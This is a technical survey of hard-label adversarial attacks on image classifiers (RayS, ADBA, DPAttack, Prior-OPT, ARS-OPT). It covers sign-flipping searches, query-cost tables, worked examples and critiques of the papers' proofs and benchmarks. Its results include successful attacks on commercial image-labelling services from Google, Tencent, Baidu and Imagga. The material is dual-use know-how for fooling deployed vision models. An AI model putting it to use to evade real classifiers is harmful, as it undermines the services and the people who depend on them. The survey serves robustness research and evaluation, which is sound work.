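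RayS flips signs in blocks because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients, so many of their signs should change together. Earlier score-based attacks had saved queries by making the same change to every pixel in a small tile. But blocks would help even if the gradients of neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Flipping a block B shortens the radius whenever the sum of wᵢdᵢ over B is positive, and the attack can correct the sign of this sum long before it finds the individual signs.

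The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a flat boundary whose normal has independent, normally distributed coordinates. Once RayS has chosen the better sign for every block of m numbers, the radius is about √m times the smallest possible. For a CIFAR-10 image this gives:

| Blocks in the stage | Numbers per block | Directions tried so far | Radius relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
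| 16 | 192 | 31 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 48 | 127 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 12 | 511 | 3.5 |
| 1,024 | 3 | 2,047 | 1.7 |

Correcting single signs in order is much slower at first. After 127 flips, the radius in this naive version would still be about 17 times the minimum, even if the search had started from a direction that crosses the boundary. When neighbouring coordinates do share signs, block flips progress faster than the table shows.

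It is less clear how far neighbouring gradient entries share signs. Chen and Gu report that the hierarchical version searches much more efficiently than the naive one, but they give no separate results for the naive version. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the largest 2% of gradient entries for ImageNet classifiers in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Stretches of equal sign around these entries were on average only about one entry long in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers, so a block that contains one of these entries will usually contain conflicting signs. Flipping the block then corrects some signs but makes others wrong, which cancels part of the benefit. Liu and colleagues call this gain cancellation.

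In the same flat model, about a quarter of the block flips pass the fast check after the first few stages. If each pass leads to a 12-step binary search, RayS averages one query per direction on checks and three on searches. The fast check avoids searches along worse directions, but searches along better ones still use most of the queries.

### A worked example with four coordinates

Let w = (−3, 1, −2, −2), and suppose that the input's score is 0.4 and that an error means a score below 0. The true boundary distance is 0.4/‖w‖₁ = 0.4/8 = 0.05, in the direction (1, −1, 1, 1). The example ignores the limits on pixel values. RayS tries seven directions:

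| Direction | w·d | L∞ radius of the fast check | Score there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 6 | unlimited | positive | discard |
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −2 | unlimited | negative | binary search finds 0.2 |
| (−1, −1, −1, −1) | 6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | discard |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | −8 | 0.2 | −1.2 | binary search finds 0.05 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | −6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | discard |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | discard |
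| (1, −1, 1, −1) | −4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | discard |

RayS first flips all four signs of the all-ones vector. The score rises along the resulting direction, so this direction never crosses the boundary. RayS then returns to the all-ones vector and flips its first half, which gives a direction that crosses at an L∞ radius of 0.2. Flipping the second half as well gives the all −1 direction again, and RayS uses another query to test it because it doesn't record the earlier failure.

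In the last stage, each block is one coordinate. Flipping coordinate 1 back to +1 gives the best possible direction, and the three remaining flips fail the fast check. Although the all-ones vector supplied the starting signs, it is only the fifth direction RayS tests.

The attack uses 27 queries, with seven for fast checks, 11 for the first binary search and nine for the second. A sign direction in four dimensions has L2 norm √4 = 2, so the first search covers L2 radii from 0 to 2 and takes 11 halvings to bring the interval below the tolerance of 0.001. The second search starts from an L2 radius of 0.4 (an L∞ radius of 0.2) and takes nine halvings. With an 11-step search along every direction that crosses the boundary, the same seven directions would have taken 62 queries.

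The result matches the true distance to within the tolerance. Each binary search returns the outer end of its final interval, so the exact L∞ radius here is about 0.05005.

### What the released code adds

The code clips every test image to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1, and Chen and Gu treat the clipping as part of the classifier. A clipped ray is no longer straight, because each pixel value changes at the same rate until it reaches 0 or 1, then stops. A pixel value that is already 0 cannot fall, so giving it a minus sign has no effect. Even with clipping, the best change for a flat boundary moves every pixel value against the sign of its weight, as far as ρ and the pixel range allow.

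Clipping also makes the first fast check possible, at an infinite radius. An infinite step in the all −1 direction turns every number into 0, so the first query is a black image, whatever the original was. A deterministic classifier always gives this image the same label. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in ten classes, so the first check succeeds for nine images out of ten. The binary search that follows starts at an L2 radius of √D, which moves every number by 1 and, after clipping, gives the same black image.

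The tolerance of 0.001 applies to the L2 radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.000018 in L∞, less than a thousandth of the 8/255 limit. The first binary search, from 55.4, takes 16 steps, while a search from 1.74, the L2 equivalent of 8/255, takes 11. This is precise enough for reporting a distance but coarse for judging single flips. If the boundary is flat and most signs are already right, correcting one more sign shortens the radius by a fraction of 2/3072 on average. At 8/255 this is an L2 change of about 0.0011, roughly the size of the tolerance. Some flips will therefore pass the fast check and use 11 queries on a search, but still be discarded because the improvement is too small for the search to detect.

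The blocks are contiguous runs of the flattened image, which lists all the red values row by row, then the green values, then the blue. When there are two blocks, the first contains every red value and the green values from the top half of the image. A block of 96 numbers covers three complete rows of one colour. Blocks of 24 numbers or fewer usually lie within one row, so they group horizontal neighbours but separate vertical ones. The code never uses square patches, and it doesn't group a pixel's three colour values unless a block is very large. It rounds fractional block sizes up, so it goes from blocks of three numbers to blocks of two and then to single numbers.

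Chen and Gu released two versions of the attack. The version for adversarially trained models processes images in batches and keeps reducing the distance until the query budget runs out. The version for undefended models handles one image at a time and can stop as soon as the adversarial example is within ε. Until it finds a misclassified image, this second version tests each direction at L∞ radii of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. All ten images are identical after clipping, so a direction that does not cross the decision boundary uses ten queries instead of one. This slightly raises the query count for images where the first direction fails.

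### Does RayS reach a local optimum?

Chen and Gu define a sign direction as a local optimum if flipping any one of its signs does not give a smaller boundary radius. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the naive version, given enough queries, returns such a direction. The proof is by contradiction. If one flip gave a smaller radius, the attack would eventually try that flip and accept it, so it could not have finished at the worse direction. (The attack has to finish at some point, because every accepted flip lowers the radius and the number of sign directions is finite.)

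This argument depends on the fast check never rejecting a better direction, which requires the label to change only once along each ray. Suppose the best radius so far is 0.05 and a new direction gives wrong labels between 0.03 and 0.04 but correct ones everywhere else up to 0.05. Its boundary radius is 0.03, but RayS discards it because the fast check at 0.05 returns the correct label. The attack can therefore finish at a direction that is not a local optimum. Chen and Gu write that the radius of a rejected direction "can only be worse", which is true only if the label changes just once along each ray.

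The binary search relies on the same assumption. If the ray crosses the decision boundary several times, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first, and RayS then records too large a radius for the new direction.

Clipping can produce several crossings even when the classifier is linear. For example, a linear classifier with weights (−2, 1) gives the input (0.9, 0.5) a score of 0.05. When both numbers increase by ρ, the score falls at first because the first number has the larger weight, and it reaches 0 at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.1 the first number reaches its maximum of 1. The second number keeps rising and pushes the score back up, so the label becomes correct again at ρ = 0.15. A fast check at any radius beyond 0.15 would miss the errors along this ray.

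The returned radius is still an upper bound on the boundary distance, because RayS only records a radius after the classifier has returned a wrong label there. (If the classifier gives random labels, a single wrong answer is weaker evidence.)

Even with one crossing per ray, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, which can be far from the best sign direction when two signs have to change together. Suppose, in two dimensions, that (1, 1) has radius 0.10, (−1, −1) has radius 0.03, and the two mixed directions never cross. No single flip improves on (1, 1), so the naive version would stay there. The hierarchical version would happen to find the better direction with its first flip, but the same problem can arise with signs in different blocks. The naive version's failure with w = (1, 1, 1, 1) is also consistent with the theorem, because the all-ones direction and all its neighbours have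 infinite radius.

The theorem also requires many queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, the hierarchical version tries 6,655 directions, each taking at least one query, before it has tested every single-number flip once. An ImageNet input of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Chen and Gu allowed 10,000 queries per image in their ImageNet tests, which is not enough to reach blocks smaller than 19 numbers. The theorem therefore does not apply to those runs, although the attack may already have found an error within ε.

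### Sign flipping and the gradient

For a flat boundary, the best sign direction is the sign of the surrogate loss's gradient, which is the direction FGSM takes. Liu and colleagues tried to show that RayS, without access to the gradient, approaches this direction on real classifiers. They proved one theorem for the naive version of RayS and another for the hierarchical version, as groundwork for their own attack.

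Theorem 1 concerns a set of m sign vectors drawn independently and uniformly at random. Let u be the gradient scaled to length 1. For a target cosine ζ and a failure probability δ, the theorem asserts that some constant C ≥ 1 exists such that

m ≥ −ln(δ) · exp(C·D·ζ²)

is enough for at least one of the vectors to have a cosine of ζ or more with u, with probability at least 1 − δ. For CIFAR-10, with D = 3,072, ζ = 0.1, δ = 0.5 and C = 1, this comes to about 1.5 × 10¹³ vectors. The paper prints the figure as 1.5¹³, which would be only about 195.

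The number of independent random vectors actually needed is much lower than 1.5 × 10¹³, though still impractical. If the gradient has many entries of similar size, its cosine with a random sign vector is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√D, or 0.018. A cosine of 0.1 is about 5.5 standard deviations from zero, so it takes about 47 million vectors to have an even chance that at least one reaches it.

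The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper limit on the chance that a random vector reaches the target, but the proof requires a lower limit. To get around this, Liu and colleagues choose C to make the two sides equal, so C depends on the gradient and on ζ. Sometimes no such C exists. For example, if the gradient has only one nonzero entry, every sign vector has a cosine of 0.018 or −0.018 with it, so no number of samples will reach 0.1.

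The naive version of RayS keeps every successful flip, so each new direction differs from the best one so far in a single coordinate rather than being drawn independently. In the flat model used for the table of blocks, the hierarchical version reaches a cosine of about 0.12 with the gradient after 127 directions. Theorem 1 shows how hard the problem would be for random guessing, and most of RayS's advantage comes from not guessing at random. Liu and colleagues note that an attack doesn't need close alignment with the gradient, citing earlier experiments in which getting the signs right for the largest 20–30% of gradient entries was enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

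Theorem 2 deals with the block search directly. Let d* be the final direction, ∇L the gradient of the loss at the original input, and G_max an upper limit on the absolute size of any gradient entry. The theorem gives

sign(∇L)·d* ≥ (‖∇L‖₁ / G_max) · (1 − ϖ), where ϖ = (η₁ + η₂ + …)/‖∇L‖₁

The left side is the number of signs that agree with the gradient minus the number that disagree. In the four-coordinate example, the loss gradient is proportional to −w = (3, −1, 2, 2), so ‖∇L‖₁ / G_max = 8/3. With no selection error, at least 2.67 more signs must agree than disagree, and all four of the signs RayS found agree.

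The error terms describe how well RayS chooses blocks. Liu and colleagues define a block's influence as the sum of the absolute values of its gradient entries at the current boundary point. The term ηₗ is the amount by which the influence of the blocks RayS selects in round l can fall short of the influence of the best single block. The term ϖ is the sum of these amounts over all rounds, divided by the total size of the gradient. The guarantee weakens as RayS misses influential blocks more often.

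Even without selection errors, the guarantee is modest. If the 3,072 gradient entries behave like independent normal numbers, with the average size of 0.8 and largest size of 3.7 given earlier, the bound is about 660, so at least 61% of the signs agree. With ϖ = 0.5, the guaranteed agreement falls to 55%, and with ϖ = 1 it is no better than chance. A CIFAR-10 image takes 12 rounds, so an average error per round of one-twelfth of the total gradient is enough to remove the guarantee. Liu and colleagues assume that the errors are small and do not derive a limit on them from the algorithm.

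The proof has other weak points. Influence adds up absolute values, but whether flipping a block helps depends on which of its signs are currently wrong. If a block has two large entries whose effects cancel, its influence is high but flipping it has almost no effect. The proof shows only that influence limits how much the loss can change, but then assumes that the change always increases with influence. It also assumes that the boundary is locally linear and that the probabilities are concentrated on two classes. It averages over the coordinates that the search never selects as if their signs were random, but RayS leaves those signs at their starting values. The last step requires all the rounds together to cover nearly the whole gradient, and comparing RayS's selection with the best block in each round does not show this.

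The experimental evidence for the link is stronger than the proof. Liu and colleagues found that the cosine between the hierarchical version's direction and the sign of the true gradient, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, increased as the attack used more queries. Agreement with FGSM is a low standard for an attack, though, since PGD finds more errors on adversarially trained networks. When the boundary curves, the gradient at the original input may not point to the closest corner. RayS can still improve on the gradient's direction because it compares distances to the boundary.

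## Query costs of RayS and its successors

Chen and Gu first tested RayS on undefended networks. For each classifier, they drew 1,000 test images that it labelled correctly, allowed at most 10,000 queries per image, and stopped as soon as the attack found a misclassified image within distance ε of the original. ε was 0.3 for MNIST, 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet. The classifiers were small seven-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the standard convolutional networks ResNet-50 and Inception V3 for ImageNet. White-box PGD succeeded on every image, so an ideal attack would reach a 100% success rate on each classifier.

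The table gives each attack's success rate, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20.9% (2,617) | 31.0% (1,531) | 14.2% (656) | 21.9% (1,674) |
| Sign-OPT | 62.8% (3,188) | 60.1% (1,649) | 36.0% (2,434) | 39.9% (1,625) |
| HopSkipJump | 91.2% (154) | 99.7% (714) | 19.9% (183) | 23.7% (362) |
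| RayS | 100% (47) | 99.8% (344) | 99.8% (296) | 98.9% (370) |

On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found errors for almost as many images as RayS but needed about twice as many queries. On ImageNet, it failed on more than three-quarters of the images. Input size probably explains much of this difference. HopSkipJump's first step uses 100 random samples to estimate the direction of the boundary's normal. By the approximation given earlier for Sign-OPT, the cosine between this estimate and the true normal is about 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.02 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values. At 0.02, fewer than 51% of the signs its L∞ version uses are correct.

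For half of the same ImageNet images, a pattern of broad horizontal bands seems to be enough for RayS to change the label within ε. If a quarter of its directions pass the fast check and each binary search takes 15 steps, RayS can test about 60 directions in 296 queries. This is just enough to finish the stage with 32 blocks, each covering 21 rows of one colour channel.

Sign-OPT's designers built it for L2 distance, and Chen and Gu point out that its poor results under L∞ do not contradict those in the Sign-OPT paper. They ran all three competing attacks with the settings from the original papers.

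### Why averages over successes mislead

On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump has a lower median query count than RayS (183 versus 296), but the medians cover different images because each counts only that attack's successes. HopSkipJump succeeded on 199 of the 1,000 images, so it had found errors for about 100 images after 183 queries, while RayS had found errors for about 500 after 296. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest images has a low median because the difficult images are excluded.

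The same effect reverses the ranking of OPT and Sign-OPT on MNIST. OPT needed fewer queries per success than Sign-OPT, but it succeeded on only a third as many images. Chen and Gu warn readers about this comparison.

A fairer average includes failed attacks, each of which uses the full 10,000 queries. On ResNet-50, this average is about 590 queries per image for RayS, 7,500 for Sign-OPT, 8,200 for HopSkipJump and 8,800 for OPT. HopSkipJump used about 41,000 queries for each error it found. Plotting the success rate against the number of queries also accounts for failures, and RayS is ahead overall in Chen and Gu's plots.

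### ADBA: comparing directions without measuring them

RayS uses most of its queries for binary searches along directions that pass the fast check. Early in the attack, measuring the distance along each direction precisely is wasteful because a better direction soon replaces it. *ADBA* keeps RayS's blocks and all-ones starting vector but replaces the exact search with a comparison between two directions.

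ADBA creates two candidate directions by flipping a different one of two neighbouring blocks in each, then queries both at the current radius. If neither produces a wrong label, ADBA discards both. If only one does, it becomes the new direction. If both do, ADBA queries them at a smaller trial radius. It reduces this radius further when both labels are wrong and increases it when both are correct, until the labels differ. It then keeps the candidate with the wrong label and records the trial radius.

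Suppose the current radius is 0.20 and two candidate directions reach the decision boundary at 0.16 and 0.12. The model gives wrong labels for both at 0.20 and correct labels for both at 0.10. At 0.15 it gives a wrong label only for the second, so ADBA keeps that direction after six queries. Measuring both boundary distances to within 0.001 would have taken 18 queries.

The printed pseudocode would get this example wrong because it lowers the upper end of the search interval to 0.10 before testing that radius. When both labels are correct there, the search can't return to larger radii. The paper's text describes the procedure correctly.

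The best trial radius is one that each candidate's boundary has an even chance of lying below. If each boundary independently lies below the trial radius with probability a, exactly one candidate gives a wrong label with probability 2a(1 − a), which peaks at ½ when a = ½. Separating a pair then takes an average of two trials, each using two queries. The ADBA-md variant applies this by using the median of a distribution fitted to measured boundary radii. With the published parameters, the first trial is at about 73% of the current radius instead of 50%. In the example, this is 0.146, which separates the candidates after four queries.

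In tests on six ImageNet classifiers, ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison, while the version that halves the interval used 4.3 to 4.8. Each ADBA-md comparison reduced the radius by less, so the attack needed more of them. On ResNet-50, it made 197 comparisons instead of 169 but still used 11% fewer queries in total.

These tests used the same rules as Chen and Gu's ImageNet experiments, with 1,000 correctly classified images per model, ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The table again gives success rates, with median queries in brackets:

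| Classifier | RayS | ADBA-md |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% (295) | 100% (115) |
| ResNet-50 | 98.8% (721) | 99.3% (273) |
| Inception V3 | 98.8% (339) | 99.7% (149) |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.8% (414) | 99.8% (202) |
| DenseNet-161 | 99.1% (358) | 99.7% (149) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.8% (321) | 99.8% (146) |

ADBA-md and RayS succeeded on nearly the same share of images, so their median query counts can be compared fairly here. ADBA-md's median was less than half that of RayS on every classifier. Within 1,000 queries, both versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% of images and RayS on about 80%.

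Some of this reduction in queries may come simply from ending searches earlier. RayS uses an L2 tolerance of 0.001, which for an ImageNet image is less than 0.000003 in L∞, while ADBA stops at an L∞ interval of 0.002. A search that starts from an L∞ radius of 0.05 takes 15 steps with RayS's tolerance and five with ADBA's, so loosening the tolerance would reduce the number of queries RayS needs too.

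ADBA is also less precise than RayS. In the example, the recorded radius is 0.15, although the boundary is at 0.12. ADBA may next accept a direction whose boundary is at 0.14, which is below the recorded radius but farther away than the current boundary. It could prevent this by comparing each winner with the previous direction, but in the paper's preliminary experiments this took too many queries for the small improvement. Skipping the comparison is reasonable for an attack that only has to get below ε, but an evaluator who wanted to estimate boundary distance would have to add a final binary search.

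### DPAttack: a better starting direction

RayS and ADBA start from the all-ones vector for every image. DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues (2026) based on their analysis of RayS, uses the image to choose a starting direction before making any queries.

It divides the image into small square blocks and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to split each block into frequencies. For each frequency, it calculates how much the strength varies from block to block, then draws random noise with the same amount of variation. It converts this noise back into pixels and keeps only the signs as the starting direction. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so the signs tend to form patches.

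On ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 along this direction, compared with 0.533 along RayS's starting direction. Many images therefore need only a small further reduction in distance to get below the 0.05 limit.

Liu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that classifiers are most sensitive at the frequencies that vary most in clean images. They report a strong correlation for standard networks, but their figures are mixed. For the brightness channel, the correlation is 0.81 on a vision transformer but only 0.03 on ResNet-50, even though the starting direction works very well there. For the two colour channels, the correlation on ResNet-50 is above 0.9. On an adversarially trained network, the correlation is positive for brightness and negative for colour.

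The full attack uses about 15 queries to choose the block size on standard models and about 25 on adversarially trained ones. It also tries a second starting direction, made from coloured squares, and keeps whichever is closer to the boundary. A simpler version fixes the block size in advance, which saves queries when the budget is very small.

DPAttack then flips signs in pairs of groups, much as ADBA does, but it keeps each run of equal signs in the starting direction together as one unit. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, this gives about 11,000 units for an ImageNet image instead of 150,528 separate numbers. When one candidate in a pair succeeds and the other fails, the attack also saves the successful one to compare with later candidates.

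The starting direction and the grouping depend on each other. With 500 queries against a vision transformer, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images when it started from the all-ones vector and 77.0% when it used DPAttack's start. Keeping DPAttack's start but switching to the new grouping raised the success rate to 85.5%. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack's start reduced the success rate of ADBA's search from 45.0% to 37.0%, but with the new grouping the rate rose to 50.5%. ADBA's equal blocks probably cut across the patches in the starting direction and undo some of its structure.

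Liu and colleagues compared the attacks on ResNet-50 and on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. The CLIP images came from ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in unusual positions and settings, and the attacker saw only the index of the best-matching category. These are the success rates at ε = 0.05 for different query budgets, using the version of DPAttack that chooses the block size itself:

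| Budget | ResNet-50: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack | CLIP: RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

DPAttack's lead over ADBA is largest at 50 queries, and its lead over RayS is largest at 100. On ResNet-50, all three attacks are within three percentage points of each other at 3,000 queries. Attacking CLIP takes many more queries, but RayS reached 96.5% on it with a budget of 30,000.

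Each success rate comes from 200 images, so one image changes it by half a percentage point. The samples also seem to differ between budgets. On CLIP, when the budget rises from 30,000 to 40,000 queries, RayS's success rate falls from 96.5% to 95.5% and its median query count falls from 940 to 651. RayS has no random steps, so a larger budget could not have made it fail on images where it had already succeeded. A gap of one or two points between attacks is therefore little evidence that one is better.

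#### Commercial services and adversarially trained models

Liu and colleagues also attacked image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu with ImageNet photographs. Because calls to these services are expensive, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA. At ε = 0.05 the results were:

| Service | ADBA success | ADBA median queries | DPAttack success | DPAttack median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
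| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

ADBA and DPAttack have similar median query counts on Google, Tencent and Baidu, but ADBA's medians cover far fewer images. ADBA's mean on these services was only 26 to 28 queries. With a large query budget, the difficult images would have raised the mean, so the attacks probably stopped early. ADBA might have succeeded on many of the remaining images with more queries. At ε = 0.1, DPAttack succeeded on at least 97% of images on all four services, while ADBA succeeded on 56% to 99%, depending on the service.

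Adversarial training removes most of DPAttack's advantage. With 1,000 queries on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images, RayS on 20.5% and ADBA on 20.0%, so each rate differed from the next by one image. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5%, RayS on 44.5% and ADBA on 45.0%. A good start saves the most queries when the boundary is close to the image and a rough pattern is enough to cross it. ADBA's comparisons take fewer queries, which also made little difference to the success rate on these networks, although its successful attacks used fewer queries than those of RayS.

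Liu and colleagues say that DPAttack's changes look similar to those of RayS and ADBA under L∞ but slightly more noticeable than those of the other attacks. They also note that choosing the block size for each image is counterproductive when the budget is under 20 queries.

### Comparing the L∞ results

The RayS, ADBA and DPAttack papers all limit the perturbation's L∞ norm to 0.05 on ImageNet, but they report different query counts for the same attack. RayS's median on ResNet-50 is 296 queries in Chen and Gu's paper, 721 in the ADBA tests, and 263 in Liu and colleagues' tests, which had a budget of 5,000 queries. ADBA's median is 339 in its original paper and 102 in Liu and colleagues' paper.

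The choice of network weights is the most likely reason for the high ResNet-50 figures in the ADBA paper. ResNet-50 is an architecture that can be trained in different ways, and the ADBA tests, run several years after Chen and Gu's experiments, used the latest weights from a public model library. On Inception V3, the two papers agree closely. Chen and Gu reported a 98.9% success rate and a median of 370 queries for RayS, and the ADBA tests found 98.8% and 339. This agreement independently supports RayS's original results and makes a faulty reimplementation an unlikely explanation for the difference on ResNet-50.

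Comparisons within one paper's tests are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers. ADBA needed fewer queries than RayS in both sets of tests, so that ranking is fairly reliable. The evidence for DPAttack's lead over ADBA so far comes only from tests by DPAttack's developers.

The survey *Back in Black* (Mahmood et al., 2021) reviews 20 attacks, including RayS, HopSkipJump and SurFree. It collects results for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet from the original papers instead of running all the attacks on the same models, so it doesn't independently confirm RayS's success rates. It does provide a framework for deciding when two published success rates describe the same task, and its chart of query counts marks each attack's norm and whether it is targeted. Mahmood and colleagues also complain that new attack papers often leave out comparisons with other leading methods.

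Similar query counts don't show that SurFree is as fast as RayS, because SurFree minimises L2 distance. Mahmood and colleagues describe SurFree as able to create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. On an ImageNet image, however, a RayS change of 0.05 in every number has an L2 norm of 19.4, so an attack that succeeds under one limit can fail under the other. The next two successors also have their main results in L2, so they cannot be ranked against RayS either.

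### Prior-OPT: gradients from a substitute model

Sign-OPT tests whether the boundary radius rises or falls along random directions, almost all of which are nearly perpendicular to the gradient of g. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds directions from one or more substitute models. The attacker has full access to these models, so querying them uses no queries to the target.

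The attacker cannot simply differentiate the substitute's boundary radius, because a binary search produces it. Ma and colleagues use the scores instead. Let h(d, λ) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, at distance λ along direction d. The substitute's boundary radius g_s(d) is where this margin reaches zero, so h(d, g_s(d)) = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

∇g_s(d) = −∇_d h / (∂h/∂λ), evaluated at λ = g_s(d)

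The denominator is a single number, so the gradient of the margin points along the same line as the gradient of the radius. One binary search on the substitute and one backward pass are enough to find this direction, which the paper calls a prior.

The prior may be very good or almost useless for the target model, and the attacker doesn't know which in advance. A simpler version, Prior-Sign-OPT, gives it the same weight as each random direction. Prior-OPT instead measures how strongly the target's radius changes along the prior. It first makes the random directions perpendicular to the prior and combines their one-query signs into a single vector v. It then measures the slope of g along the prior p and along v, using binary searches on the target:

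ĝ = [g(d + σp) − g(d)]/σ · p + [g(d + σv) − g(d)]/σ · v

Here p and v have length 1, and σ is a small step. If the prior is useless, its measured slope is near zero, so it has almost no effect. Each update needs a couple of extra binary searches.

Formulas derived by Ma and colleagues show that Prior-OPT can gain more from a prior than Prior-Sign-OPT does. Suppose an attack on a CIFAR-10 image uses 200 directions and a prior whose cosine with the true gradient is 0.3. Sign-OPT, which uses no prior, produces a gradient estimate with a cosine of about 0.20. Prior-Sign-OPT raises this only to 0.21, because it counts the prior as just one of the 200 directions, while Prior-OPT raises it to about 0.36. If the prior's cosine exceeds 0.61, Prior-Sign-OPT does worse than Sign-OPT.

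The practical gain depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. The experiments measured mean L2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet images. Against ResNet-101, with the closely related ResNet-50 as the substitute, Prior-OPT reached a distance of 7.1 after 2,000 queries, compared with 21.2 for Sign-OPT. Against the Swin Transformer, which has a very different design, the same substitute reduced the distance only from 53.4 to 39.4. Adding the transformer-like ConViT as a second substitute lowered it to 18.0, and using five substitutes lowered it to 12.1.

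Ma and colleagues say that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms every other method in untargeted attacks, but it did worse than Sign-OPT when it had only one, poorly matched substitute model. Against a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 as its substitute reached a mean distance of 5.2 after 10,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 4.6 without any substitute. Adding ConViT as a second substitute reduced Prior-OPT's distance to 3.6. Using a small number of random directions gives faster progress at first, but makes the estimates too noisy for the later stages.

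An attacker with suitable substitute models has information that RayS, ADBA and DPAttack do not use. Comparing query counts alone would not account for this advantage, even under the same norm.

### ARS-OPT: faster descent on the boundary radius

OPT, Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT all update the direction by ordinary gradient descent. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* introduces ARS-OPT, which changes how the attack uses the gradient estimate without improving the estimate itself. It adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard way of using momentum from earlier steps.

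The attack keeps the current direction d and a second vector m, which accumulates earlier updates. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Mix the two vectors to get a look-ahead direction, d̃ = (1 − α)d + αm.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at d̃ from one-query signs, as Sign-OPT does, and measure the slope along the resulting vector.
3. Step from d̃ against this estimate to get the new d, and update m with a rescaled version of the same estimate.

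ARS-OPT rescales its gradient estimate because the measured slope recovers only the part of the gradient that lies along the estimated vector. For a CIFAR-10 image and 200 signs, the cosine is about 0.2, so this part is on average 1/24 of the full gradient. Multiplying it by 24 before updating m makes the estimate correct on average, though still noisy. Both updates use the same signs and measured slope, so keeping a second vector doesn't double the number of queries.

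The paper proves an upper bound on the expected gap between the current radius and the best possible one, and this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T², where T is the number of iterations. This guarantee is much stronger than the earlier ones for OPT and Sign-OPT, which concern only the size of the gradient. But the rates for the accelerated random search method behind ARS-OPT depend on assumptions about convexity and smoothness. The boundary radius of a neural network is not generally convex, so the attack may still stop at a local minimum.

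The experiments cover CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a CLIP-based model. The paper reports better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks, with L2 distance as the main objective. A second version, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from substitute models the same way Prior-OPT does. Since ARS-OPT changes the optimiser and Prior-OPT changes the gradient estimate, an attacker can combine their benefits. Neither change transfers directly to RayS, because RayS does not estimate gradients.

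### Targeted attacks

All the RayS results above are for untargeted attacks, and Ma and colleagues list the lack of targeted attacks as one of the method's restrictions. The search must start from a direction that leads to the required misclassification. An untargeted attack usually finds one with its first very large steps, because almost any wrong label is enough. A targeted attack on ImageNet needs one particular label out of 1,000. The model will rarely assign that label to the saturated images these steps produce, so the fast check keeps failing and the search has no radius to improve.

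Sign-OPT and Prior-OPT avoid this problem by starting from a real image of the target class, but targeted attacks are still much harder than untargeted ones. On the vision transformer, Sign-OPT's mean L2 distance after 10,000 queries was 13.9 for targeted attacks, about three times its untargeted distance.

Substitute models also help less. A ray that reaches the target class on the attacked model may reach a different class on the substitute, or never reach the target class. Ma and colleagues then have to choose another target class for the substitute, so its gradient describes a different boundary. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT with two substitutes had a mean distance of 12.7, compared with 8.3 for Sign-OPT and 7.5 for Prior-Sign-OPT, which gives the substitutes less influence.

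DPAttack's starting direction has a similar weakness. It reproduces the strength of each frequency in the image but ignores phase, which determines where the patterns line up to form edges and shapes. Liu and colleagues say this may limit its ability to steer an image towards a particular class, and suggest that future work take the phase from an image of the target class.

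## Average decision-boundary distance as a measurement

If a hard-label attack keeps reducing its best radius until the queries run out, it produces a distance for every test image. Chen and Gu average these distances and call the result the average decision boundary distance, or ADBD.

### The true value and the estimate

For test inputs x₁ … xₙ, let ρ(xᵢ) be the L∞ boundary distance, the size of the smallest change that gives xᵢ a label other than the correct one. Then

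ADBD = (1/n) · [ ρ(x₁) + ρ(x₂) + … + ρ(xₙ) ]

The true ADBD depends only on the classifier and the test set. An attack can only estimate it, and because each radius the attack returns is an upper bound on the true distance, the average is an upper bound on the true ADBD. Papers use the same name for the true value and the estimate, but a published ADBD is always an estimate, and it means little without the name of the attack and the query budget.

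### Average distortion leaves out the survivors

Many papers report a similar-looking number, the average distortion, which is the mean size of the changes in successful attacks. It leaves out every image for which the attack found no adversarial example within ε.

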